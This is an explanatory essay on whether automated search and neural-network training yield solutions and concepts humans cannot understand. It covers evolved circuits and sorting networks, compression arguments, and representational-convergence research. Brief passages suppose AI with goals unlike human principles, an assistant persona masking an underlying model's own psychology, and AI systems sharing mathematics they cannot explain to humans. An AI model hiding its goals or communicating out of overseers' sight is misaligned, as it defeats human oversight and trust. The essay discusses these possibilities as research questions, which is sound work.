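# Machine-learned solutions that humans cannot understand, and whether growing computing power makes an alien intelligence plausible

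## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Machine learning produces software without anyone writing out the solution to the problem. A person writes a learning algorithm and decides how to score attempts at a task. The algorithm then adjusts a system, by trial and error or from examples, until the system performs the task. Because no person wrote the resulting solution, there is no guarantee that anyone can explain it, and people who build such systems have often found that they can't.

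Some people go further and argue that a large enough automated search might one day produce an intelligence that nobody understands, perhaps one very unlike a human mind, and perhaps with little warning. They point out that evolution, which also works by trial and error and has no designer, produced human intelligence, and that computers keep getting cheaper and faster. This argument combines several claims, and someone can sensibly accept some of them and reject the rest.

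### How an automated search works

Evolutionary search copies, varies and selects candidate designs over many generations. Suppose the task is to find the number that gives 12 when multiplied by 3, and the program has no way to divide. It starts with the random guesses 1, 3, 6 and 9. Multiplied by 3, they give 3, 9, 18 and 27, so they miss by 9, 3, 6 and 15. The program replaces the two worst guesses with slightly altered copies of 3 and 6, say 3.5 and 5.2. The best guess is now 3.5, which misses by 1.5. After more rounds, the guesses cluster around 4. The program selects guesses only by how far they miss, so nobody has to explain why 3.5 beats 6.

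The same loop produces much odder results when it works on formulas instead of numbers. The journalist Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994) describes an experiment by John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, who wanted a formula for determining which of two intertwined spirals a point lay on. Koza's program began with 10,000 random formulas, scored them on about 200 points, and swapped pieces between formulas over many generations. The winning formula classified the points perfectly, but it was a huge nested expression of sines and conditionals that Kelly called "code that only an alien would write".

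Koza eventually figured out how the formula worked by going back through its ancestors. Kelly adds that almost any high-school algebra student could have described the spirals in one line. The scoring gave no credit for brevity, so it didn't steer the search toward that line. When Koza rewarded simplicity from the start, he got simple formulas that performed worse.

Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, keeps a single candidate and uses calculus to improve it. A neural network consists of many connected units that do simple arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on numbers called weights. In a version of the same toy problem with one weight, *w*, the output is 3*w* and the error is (3*w* − 12)². At *w* = 1 the error is 81 and its slope is −54, so raising *w* will lower the error. The program raises *w* by a small fraction of the slope's size (2% here), to 2.08. The next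 two steps take it to 2.77 and 3.21, and the steps shrink as it nears 4. A large network has billions of weights, and the program adjusts them all at once.

Evolutionary search uses only information about which candidates did better, while gradient descent also uses information about which way to adjust the solution. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), accordingly lists artificial evolution and machine learning as separate routes to artificial intelligence. Neural networks are not produced by a rerun of evolution, but they are still solutions that nobody wrote, so the old argument remains relevant. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed" and says that, to a first approximation, it comes from repeating one straightforward optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing.

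### Where the argument came from

Most of the ideas behind the argument appear in Alan Turing (1950), which proposed judging machine intelligence by an imitation game. Turing suggested building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it. He did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would try one, alter it and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to genes, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of the kind of change that will fix it.

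Turing then remarked that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, but might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

Turing compared most human minds to an atomic pile below critical size, where the disturbance from each incoming neutron dies away. In a big enough pile, the disturbance keeps growing. He asked whether a machine could go supercritical in the same way, which hints at a sudden change. He presented the analogy as something that tends to produce belief and did not claim it was a convincing argument.

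Turing saw the problem as mainly one of programming and did not rely on faster hardware. He thought the machines probably did not need to be any faster, since parts of them already ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

By the time Kelly wrote, people had started breeding programs on real computers. One was Danny Hillis, who built the Connection Machine, a computer with 64,000 parallel processors. He wanted to evolve software that could fly an aeroplane, with small parasitic programs trying to make it crash, and said he would rather fly on a plane run by that software than on one run by software he had written himself. Kelly predicted that the evolved software would work flawlessly but that nobody would understand it. It would be a tangle of 5 million strands, of which perhaps 2 million were needed. He thought that engineers who use evolution generally gain power but give up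 control.

Kelly also worried that the whole programme would take too long, because evolution is very slow. In *Out of Control* he raised this with Tom Ray, who bred self-copying programs inside a computer. Ray admitted that he worried about it too, but pointed out that a human generation lasts thirty years, while a generation of his programs lasts a fraction of a second. He could also raise the mutation rate. Computing speed helps make up for the slowness of evolution here, a role it did not have in Turing's version.

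### The premises, and which of them stand alone

Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Automated search can find designs that work and that their makers do not understand.
2. Biological evolution is an automated search, and it produced minds.
3. Evolution's success was not a freak, so another search of similar power would probably succeed too.
4. Computing gets exponentially cheaper, so a search of that power will become affordable.
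5. Therefore people could produce a mind by automated search, and could do it without understanding what they had produced.
6. That mind might be foreign to ours.
7. It might arrive without warning.

The claim that search produces designs its makers don't understand is independent of any claim about minds. Koza's spiral formula is decent evidence that search produces such designs, but it is no evidence that search can produce intelligence. Biological evolution would still have produced minds if every program people ever evolved had been easy to understand.

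Many statements of the argument leave out the claim that evolution didn't produce intelligence by a fluke. Chalmers gives a version with two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, so can we, before long. He notes that a critic could reply that evolution needed enormous luck. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) develop that reply into a serious problem in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, every civilisation that looks back at its own history will find that evolution succeeded, because the planets where it failed contain nobody to look. Because of this observation selection effect, we can't straightforwardly infer from our own existence which case is ours.

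Whether the argument needs cheap computing depends on how people plan to use evolution's example. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two plans. In the first, engineers take evolution's success as a sign that creating intelligence isn't extremely hard, then solve the problem their own way. This requires no giant simulation, but it does require some independent reason to trust the engineers. In the second, they rerun something like evolution on fast computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a century of Moore's law would not provide enough computing power to do this with a straightforward simulation.

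The choice also affects how well the argument supports the claim that nobody would understand the resulting mind. Engineers who build a mind from their own insights presumably understand a fair amount of it, while people who only run a search may understand almost none of it. The version of the argument that needs less computing power therefore also leads to a mind that people understand better. Gradient descent falls between the two, since people design the network and the training but not the solution.

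Even if computing is cheap, lack of computing power may not be what limits AI. In 2010 Chalmers thought the biggest bottleneck was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he concluded that hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI would arrive.

The last two claims on the list don't follow from the ones before them. Nobody can fully explain how a human brain works, yet human brains are not foreign to us. Understanding a system is also different from predicting what it will do, and either is possible without the other. Turing's teacher could be largely ignorant of what happened inside the machine and still predict quite a lot of its behavior. Turing had also written a small program, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He knew exactly what was in it, but he defied anyone to predict its replies to new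 numbers by studying its earlier replies.

A separate argument for suddenness is that a machine better than humans at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on in a runaway process. Chalmers traces this argument to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. The argument would hold even if people understood every step.

### What FLOP and Moore's law measure

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Scoring a guess in the toy search above takes two, because it multiplies by 3 and then subtracts 12. FLOP measures the total amount of work, and FLOP per second measures speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, lists a 2025 Nvidia chip, the Blackwell Ultra, at 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second for numbers stored in 32 bits. At that speed, the chip would perform about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a day. Chips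 run faster on less precise numbers, so comparing their speeds means little unless the precision is the same.

Moore's law is an observation about chip manufacturing, not about intelligence or even directly about the speed of a computer. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every 12 months and reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*, the forecast concerned the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component. Moore expressed confidence in it for only about ten years. In 1975 he slowed the future rate to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

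People also use the name loosely for the steady fall in the price of computing, and the argument depends on this sense. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts how many calculations per second an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, using chips that are used for large AI models or designed for machine learning. The figures are theoretical peaks, so they somewhat overstate actual performance. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar for AI chips grows about 49% a year, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. Such growth is "exponential", which means that it compounds. At 49% a year, a dollar buys twice as much computing after about 21 months, and about 54 times as much after ten years if the trend lasts.

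### Three ways of not understanding

"Humans cannot understand it" can mean at least three things, and they differ a lot in how much evidence they need.

An *unexplained solution* is one that works although nobody has yet explained why. A cook may discover that pancake batter improves after a night in the fridge without knowing why, and a chemist might or might not find the reason quickly. Koza's formula was an unexplained solution until he traced it. In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a 2016 Web of Stories interview, Hillis recalled that he could read every line of the number-sorting programs he had evolved and still couldn't explain why they worked. He compared this with a tiny roundworm, *C. elegans*. Biologists know each of its few hundred nerve cells and how they connect, but by his account they can't really say how the worm's nervous system works.

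An *unsurveyable solution* has steps that anyone could follow, but too many for a person to take in as a whole. An example is adding up every till receipt that a supermarket chain prints in a year. A child could check any single addition, but nobody could check them all.

An *untranslatable representation* is an internal distinction that a system uses but for which humans have no adequate concept, and perhaps could never have one. A dog handler can establish that a dog tells two scents apart, predict which one it will follow and rely on its choice, without knowing what the difference is to the dog. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *Xeno-Interpretability*. Researchers might locate a pattern inside a model, alter it and measure how the model's behaviour changes, and still be unable to say what the pattern represents.

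Lacking a word for something limits understanding less than lacking the concept. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue, where English speakers can just say "blue". But an English speaker can still see the difference and learn the two words within a minute.

Hillis suspected that some working systems may never be understandable, because people understand things by turning them into stories of cause and effect, and some things are too complex for that. He may be right, but a designer's failure to explain a program shows only that it is unexplained so far. Showing that it is unsurveyable requires an argument about its length, and it is much harder to show that it is untranslatable, because that requires an argument about the limits of human concepts.

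### What "alien" can mean

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish several uses of "alien" in current writing about AI, and it helps to split them slightly further.

In the mildest sense, "alien" means having an unfamiliar origin. Neural networks are alien in this sense by definition, since they come from an optimisation procedure rather than from biology and childhood. Little follows from this, because a system with a strange origin could have quite ordinary ideas, particularly if it learned them from human writing.

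Pachocki argues that machine intelligence isn't directly comparable to human intelligence, partly because current training methods improve skills faster when they are easy to measure. A system could therefore have an unfamiliar mix of abilities, far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others. It could be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability.

Whether an AI has unfamiliar goals is a separate question from whether humans can understand its solutions. Pachocki thinks nobody can assume that machine intelligence holds to human principles by default, because it comes from such a different process. Pierucci and colleagues also discuss the hypothesis that the helpful assistant users meet is a role played by an underlying model with its own psychology. The researchers they cite for it present it as one extreme in a range of possibilities. Even goals like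 that might be easy to describe in ordinary words, as is the bizarre goal of filling the world with paperclips.

The strongest sense is unfamiliar concepts, which are the untranslatable representations described above. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish these from ideas, such as a surprising scientific hypothesis, that humans would have been unlikely to think of but can follow once somebody explains them. They consider it an open empirical question whether trained models contain concepts that no explanation could convey, and a model's unusual origin, uneven abilities or odd goals would do little to settle it.

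## Theoretical reasons for and against solutions beyond human understanding

There are two mathematical arguments that machines could have solutions or ideas that humans can't understand. Both rely on there being far more possible solutions or ideas than short descriptions for them. The main counterargument is that systems that learn about the same world will tend to arrive at the same ideas.

### Most long programs have no shorter description

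The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The letters "ab" repeated a million times make a text of two million characters, but its Kolmogorov complexity is low because a one-line program can print it. A record of two million coin tosses is almost certainly incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the record itself can print it.

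Nearly all long strings are incompressible, which can be proved by counting. There are eight strings of three binary digits, but only seven shorter strings (four with two digits, two with one digit, and the empty string). Even if every shorter string were a program that printed a different three-digit string, one three-digit string would have no shorter program. In general, there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* digits and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten digits shorter. So no method of compression can shorten more than about one string in 1,000 by more than ten digits.

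A program is a string of digits, so the same counting applies to programs. It also applies to what programs do, which matters more here because a long program may do something very simple. Suppose a bank's program approves or refuses a loan based on an applicant's answers to 20 yes/no questions. There are about a million possible sets of answers, and the program's rule must give a decision for each, so it amounts to a string of about a million digits. Most such rules have no description much shorter than the full table of decisions.

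The argument for solutions beyond human understanding also needs the premise that understanding is a kind of compression. This is a reasonable view of some sciences. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) judge progress in physics by whether a discovery compresses more phenomena into a simpler and more powerful mathematical structure. If understanding always works this way and most solutions can't be compressed, nobody could understand most solutions.

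### Why incompressible things can still be understandable

People understand many things that hardly compress at all, such as a phone book, which is mostly a list of arbitrary numbers. The bank's table of a million decisions would likewise be unsurveyable but not untranslatable, since anyone could look up an applicant and see the decision. If there were no reason behind the decisions, people would not be failing to grasp one. For example, if the bank had filled in the table by tossing a coin, someone who knew that would understand it about as well as possible.

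People also rarely need an exact description. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) argues that an explanation has to contain less information than the system it explains, and recalls Borges's story of a map as large as the empire it showed, which later generations found useless. If income and existing debts predicted 95% of the bank's decisions, most people would say they understood the rule fairly well, even if the other 5% had no pattern. Demichelis himself thinks full transparency is a vain hope. A partial explanation can leave out the one case somebody cares about, but this is a weaker objection than saying nobody can understand the system.

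A short description doesn't guarantee understanding either. A short program can print the digits of pi, but most people who saw a million digits from the middle would take them for noise. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so when researchers fail to find a short description of a particular long solution, they can almost never prove that there isn't one. The counting argument shows that incompressible solutions are common among all possible solutions, but it can't be used to tell whether a particular solution is incompressible.

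### Whether training favours compressible solutions

The counting argument is about solutions picked at random from all possible solutions, but training picks them differently. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, each on or off. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a third number, and answers yes if the total is above zero. If each of the three numbers can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. Twelve of them always answer no, whatever the inputs, and only one answers yes exactly when both inputs are on. Choosing the settings at random would therefore produce the first rule twelve times as often as the second, more interesting one.

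*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) presents evidence of the same bias in larger networks. With random weights, no function turned out to be both probable and complex, at least when the researchers measured complexity with a method related to file compression. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) discusses a bound on this bias, which has roughly the form

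P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) − *b*)

where P(*f*) is the chance that random weights produce the function *f*, *K*(*f*) is a computable estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity, and *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the ceiling on the probability by a constant factor. The bound is only a ceiling, so some simple functions may be rare too.

Gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them, and it's plausible but not certain that it mostly reaches functions that were already common among networks with random weights. Researchers widely expect real-world data to be highly structured, and if it is, there are fairly simple rules for a network to find. But a network that has to name the capital of every country still has to store the capitals, whatever its bias toward simple functions.

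A simple function can also have a complicated mechanism. Koza's tangled spiral formula did a job that a high-school student could describe in one line. Training might similarly favour behaviour that humans can describe but implement it in millions of weights that they can't follow. The simplicity bias is a reason to expect that short explanations of trained networks often exist, but not that they will be easy to find.

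### More distinctions than descriptions

The second counting argument is meant to support the stronger conclusion that some distinctions inside a network are untranslatable. Pierucci and colleagues begin with the network's internal state, the list of numbers that its units produce while it processes an input. They count any way of dividing the possible states into two groups as a *property*. One property might belong to all the states in which the network is processing something about Paris, and another to a random scatter of states with nothing else in common.

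Any description people write, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols. All such strings fit on one numbered list, with the one-symbol strings first, then the two-symbol strings, and so on. Mathematicians call a collection that fits on such a list countable.

If the numbers inside the network can take any value on a continuous scale, the network has infinitely many states, and a theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor implies that the properties of those states cannot all fit on a numbered list. The argument starts with a numbered list of every finite description and an endless sequence of different states, numbered state 1, state 2 and so on. A new property can then be defined so that state 1 has it exactly when the first description does not apply to state 1, state 2 has it exactly when the second description does not apply to state 2, and so on.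 This property differs from each description on the list for at least one state, so no finite description picks it out.

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has a finite number of states, *N*, and 2ᴺ properties. A person could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it, so the strict impossibility no longer holds. Three on/off units have only 8 states and 256 properties, but 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. By the incompressibility argument, most properties still have no description short enough to be useful.

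The proof is sound but reveals little about trained networks. It applies equally well to anything that varies continuously, such as the temperature of a cup of tea, so it doesn't by itself show that a system has ideas beyond human understanding. Pierucci and colleagues agree that most properties are arbitrary and have no significance for the network. They count an internal structure as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and makes a reproducible difference to what the network does. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that trained models use any representations for which humans lack a concept.

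The gap between properties and descriptions may be irrelevant to untranslatable representations, because the proof concerns properties that nobody could specify. Any distinction that a network uses on a real computer has a finite description, consisting of the network's code and weights plus an instruction about where to look, so researchers could specify it even if they could not translate it.

Pierucci and colleagues give other reasons to take the possibility seriously. They expect language models to share many human concepts, because the models learn mostly from human writing, but they see no reason for the overlap to be complete, since training also builds whatever intermediate distinctions help with prediction. They also argue that the evidence so far is biased. Researchers usually choose a human concept, such as truthfulness, and then look for it inside a model, so they mostly find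 human concepts.

Pierucci and colleagues ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Humans have no natural answer, but if a network represents both as lists of numbers, averaging the lists gives a midpoint. They don't consider this midpoint interesting in itself, but it would be if the network used it in some consistent way.

### Finding a representation before interpreting it

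Their proposed test therefore leaves interpretation until last. Researchers would first look for an internal pattern that recurs across many inputs, without assuming what it represents. They would then strengthen or remove the pattern and measure how the network's output changed. For comparison, they would change random patterns by the same amount, because any large disturbance will probably affect the output.

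The researchers would need to fix the procedure in advance and confirm the effect on fresh data, because a team that tries thousands of patterns and thousands of outcomes is bound to find some striking coincidences. They would try to interpret the pattern only after it passed these checks. If its location and effects stayed stable but every label they tried proved weak or unreliable, it would be a candidate for an untranslatable representation.

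A representation can be strange without being beyond human understanding. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a pattern that makes the first and fifteenth words of a text more likely to contain the letter *a*. This would be a very odd thing for a model to represent, but anybody can understand it from that description. Their more exotic examples are also hypothetical, and they don't report an untranslatable representation from any actual model.

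Even a pattern that seemed untranslatable would be ambiguous evidence, because labels often fail for ordinary reasons. Demichelis compares the interpreter of a network to a linguist imagined by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The linguist sees a rabbit and hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai", which could mean the rabbit, its ears or the way it is sitting. Demichelis also discusses an image classifier that confused wolves with snow, because every wolf in its training photographs was standing in snow. A researcher who labelled its internal pattern "wolf" would find that the label fit some pictures but not others, and might think the pattern untranslatable until they tried the label "snow".

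The proposed test could thus show that a representation is real, influences the network and remains unexplained. This would be useful, particularly to anyone monitoring the network, but Pierucci and colleagues accept that such a representation might later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation.

### Why learners might converge on the same concepts

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different designs, tasks and types of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, because the same world underlies all their data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, images and text are like those shadows, and capable networks increasingly model the reality that produced them.

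Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures towards convergence. Fewer ways of representing the world work for a hundred tasks than for one. Larger networks can express more functions, so two large networks are more likely than two small ones to both reach the best solution. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which should stop a large one from using its spare capacity for a needlessly complicated solution unique to it. Huh and colleagues conjecture that this bias towards simplicity gets stronger as networks grow.

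Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made of discrete events. Suppose that thunder and lightning each occur in 10% of moments, and both occur together in 8%. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in only 1% of moments, so they coincide eight times as often as chance would predict. Huh and colleagues show that certain learning algorithms place two observations closer together the higher this ratio is (strictly, the similarity matches the ratio's logarithm, up to a constant). An algorithm that learns from video and one that learns from written reports would find the same ratio and therefore learn the same similarities.

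This works only if each type of data records every event without loss or confusion. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the video and the text yield identical ratios because of this assumption, and considers the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that a written account of a total solar eclipse leaves out much of the experience and that a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. They found that language models aligned better with vision models when captions were longer and more detailed, which fits the idea that lost information limits convergence.

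The evidence from real networks is suggestive. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images in more similar ways, while the weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. They found each image's nearest neighbours according to the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours according to the language model, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per image, this means the two models typically shared one or two. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

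### What remained after recalibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when there is no real similarity. One cause is width, the number of values a network uses to represent each item. When this number is large compared with the number of items, two unrelated representations can look similar by chance. The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so it is more likely that at least one pair gets a high score by chance.

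To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then recalculated the similarity. Any similarity that remained had to come from chance. They repeated this many times and set the zero point of a new scale at the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. If the zero point was 0.3 and the real score was 0.4, the corrected score would be (0.4 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.14. When a study reported the best match between layers, they also took the best match after each shuffle, so that the real and shuffled scores were selected in the same way.

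They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and captions. It lowered the correlation between the language models' ability and one standard measure of global similarity, which compares the overall arrangement of items, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for a measure of local similarity, based on which items are nearest to each other, stayed near 0.85. The width problem has little effect on the local measure, because with ten neighbours and 1,024 items, unrelated models would score only about 0.01.

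The networks roughly agreed on which items were neighbours but not on exactly how far apart those neighbours were, much as two supermarkets may both shelve pasta near tomato sauce and shampoo near soap but arrange their aisles quite differently. Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on which items are near each other but not on a single overall arrangement. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic version rather than a refutation. The correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, and they don't claim to have proved that global convergence never happens.

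Later work has not settled what causes the agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to, and argues that the data used to compare them must matter too. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the apparent agreement reflects chance correlations. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), which studies systems that learn to predict how an environment changes, reports evidence for convergence but finds that a network's architecture constrains it.

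Two models can also represent the same items as neighbours without sharing a concept. One might sort bananas by colour and another by ripeness, and both would put the green ones together.

### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different minds in the same environment would settle on the same high-level concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) includes a theorem that gives conditions under which one mind's concept can always be expressed in terms of another's.

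Imagine that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the two halves of a tank of gas, but may think about the gas in different ways. Alice thinks about its temperature. This is what Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- **Mediation:** once Alice knows the temperature, details about one half of the tank tell her nothing more about the other half.
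- **Redundancy:** she can work out the temperature from either half alone.

Suppose Bob's concepts also account for everything that connects the two halves. His concepts must then contain anything the halves have in common. This includes the temperature, since Alice can work it out from either half. So Bob's concepts must determine the temperature, even if he has never thought about temperature as such.

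Wentworth and Lorell also prove that nothing weaker would provide this guarantee. Bob might use an awkward concept, such as the complete state of the left half of the tank. This satisfies mediation, because someone who knows everything about the left half can't learn more about it from the right. If Alice wants her concept to be translatable whatever Bob uses, she must be able to determine it from the left half alone and, by the same reasoning, from the right half alone.

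The theorem tolerates some imprecision. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The same side usually comes up more often in the second batch, but not always. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has, on average, only about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss.

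The theorem is good evidence that translation between very different minds is possible, but it applies only under certain conditions. It requires natural latents, which don't always exist, and Alice and Bob must make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts. If a human concept is natural, and an AI's concepts fully account for the same connections, then the AI's concepts determine the human one. But the theorem guarantees that an AI's concept can be expressed in human terms only if human concepts fully account for those connections.

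Suppose an AI discovered a link between two diseases that no doctor had noticed. Its predictions would differ from the doctors', and the doctors' concepts would not account for the link, so the theorem would no longer guarantee a translation. Doctors might still understand the link once someone explained it. But people who expect alien concepts expect them mainly where an AI predicts better than humans do, and the theorem does not guarantee a translation in those cases.

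Different purposes could also lead to different concepts. According to *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021), how good an abstraction is depends on the questions it is used to answer. Treating a table as a frictionless plane works well for predicting roughly where a block will slide, but not for predicting how warm the block will get. A mind with very different questions might reasonably ignore things humans care about and track things they don't.

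### Why agreement between machines is not agreement with humans

Pierucci and colleagues observe that two independently trained systems could converge on the same distinction without humans having any concept for it. Dogs in a park, for example, might all sort its smells in much the same way without their owners knowing the categories. Evidence that networks converge on the same distinctions therefore has to be combined with separate evidence that humans share them.

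Huh and colleagues cite some evidence of this kind, including studies in which the internal activity of neural networks resembled brain activity. They suggest that brains and machines face similar problems in extracting structure from images, sounds and text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats it as an extra assumption that brains share the representation on which models supposedly converge. If they do, models should match brain activity better when they are larger, trained on more tasks, or trained on several kinds of data.

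A machine's representation might closely match one in every human brain and still baffle everyone who tried to interpret it, because people may not have the concept in a form they can use. For example, the human brain locates sounds partly by using tiny differences in when they reach each ear, but most people don't know these differences exist and couldn't report one if asked.

Networks may also agree because they share human influences, rather than because they have each captured the structure of reality. Many learn from overlapping collections of human text and photographs, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often try to make systems that resemble humans. This is a reason to expect such networks to share many human concepts, but it gives much less reason to expect the same from a system that learned without human examples. Huh and colleagues also restrict their hypothesis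 to systems that perform well at many tasks, and accept that a specialised system might do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

Shalyt and colleagues raise what they call a provocative possibility, that AI systems could make discoveries using new kinds of mathematics that they can communicate to each other but can't explain to humans. They don't claim that this has happened, but if it did, the systems would agree closely with each other.

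## Circuits, programs and instruments designed by automated search

Engineers have used automated search to design circuits, programs and scientific instruments for decades, and some of them later analysed the results to find out how they worked. These cases give some idea of which solutions a real search will find and how many of those solutions people can explain afterwards, which we can't work out from counting arguments.

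### Sorting networks and their parasites

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts numbers in order. A network for three numbers can compare the first with the second, then the second with the third, then the first with the second again, swapping each pair that is in the wrong order. It turns 9 7 4 into 7 9 4, then 7 4 9, then 4 7 9. The same three comparisons sort any three numbers.

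In the 1960s several people competed to find the sorting network that used the fewest comparisons for 16 numbers. A method from 1962 needed 65, and its inventors conjectured that nobody could do better. Others got down to 63 in 1964, then 62 and 60 in 1969. *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) tried evolutionary search on the same problem.

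His program kept 65,536 candidate networks at a time. It scored each one by how many sample lists it sorted correctly, discarded the worse half, and bred the rest by splicing their lists of comparisons together, with occasional random changes. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network needed 65 comparisons, which only matched the 1962 result.

Hillis noticed two problems. Once the program had found a decent network, it could rarely improve the network without first making it worse. In Web of Stories' *The two-dimensional landscape of evolution*, he compares this to exploring hilly country by always stepping uphill, which leaves you stuck on a small hill when there is a mountain further away. The tests had also become too easy. Almost every surviving network passed them, so the scores were little help in telling which networks were better.

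He therefore evolved the tests as well. A second population, which he called parasites, consisted of groups of 10 to 20 lists, and each group scored a point for every list that the network paired with it failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, the lists that exposed it multiplied, and those networks lost their advantage. The best network from these runs needed 61 comparisons, one more than the human record. More computing does not fully explain the improvement. Using a few hard tests instead of many easy ones reduced the computing time for each generation, though this also made longer runs practical.

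Hillis started his population with 32 comparisons already in place, because most of the best known networks began with them, and only the rest began at random. More than half of the 61 comparisons may therefore have come from human designs. Kelly's account in *Out of Control* leaves out these starting comparisons and describes the programs as random at the start.

Hillis's later remark that he could read evolved sorting programs but not explain them is less worrying than it sounds, because he could be certain that a network worked without knowing why. A network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list, so 2¹⁶ (65,536) tests are enough to prove that a 16-number network works. The 1990 paper also prints the whole network on part of a page, so anyone can look for an explanation. In the 2016 interview on Web of Stories, Hillis said that the evolved programs were much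 more efficient than any he could write. However, the 1969 human design was still slightly shorter than his best network.

### A circuit without a clock

Adrian Thompson produced the most famous evolved circuit at the University of Sussex. His 1996 paper, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes an evolutionary search that tested every candidate on a physical chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which software can rewire. It had 64 × 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours and pass the result on. A string of 1,800 bits specified what all 100 cells did.

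The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial for a circuit with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one, nor any outside components that could measure time. A cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds and one of the slower tone ten times as long. The task is like asking a roomful of people who each react within a second to tell a wait of about six hours from one of more than two days, without a clock.

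Thompson started with 50 random strings. The program loaded each one onto the chip, played the two tones in ten half-second bursts, in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred 49 new ones to fill the rest, with an average of 2.7 random changes in each. The scoring gave credit for small improvements. Thompson's earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed.

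The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 650, the best circuit had begun to respond differently to the two tones, and by about generation 4,100 it made no visible mistakes. Thompson stopped the search at generation 5,000.

By then the program had run about 250,000 trials, out of roughly 10⁵⁴² possible strings. At five seconds each, the trials alone took about two weeks. A faster computer would hardly have helped, because the ordinary desktop PC running the search spent nearly all of that time waiting for the tones to finish.

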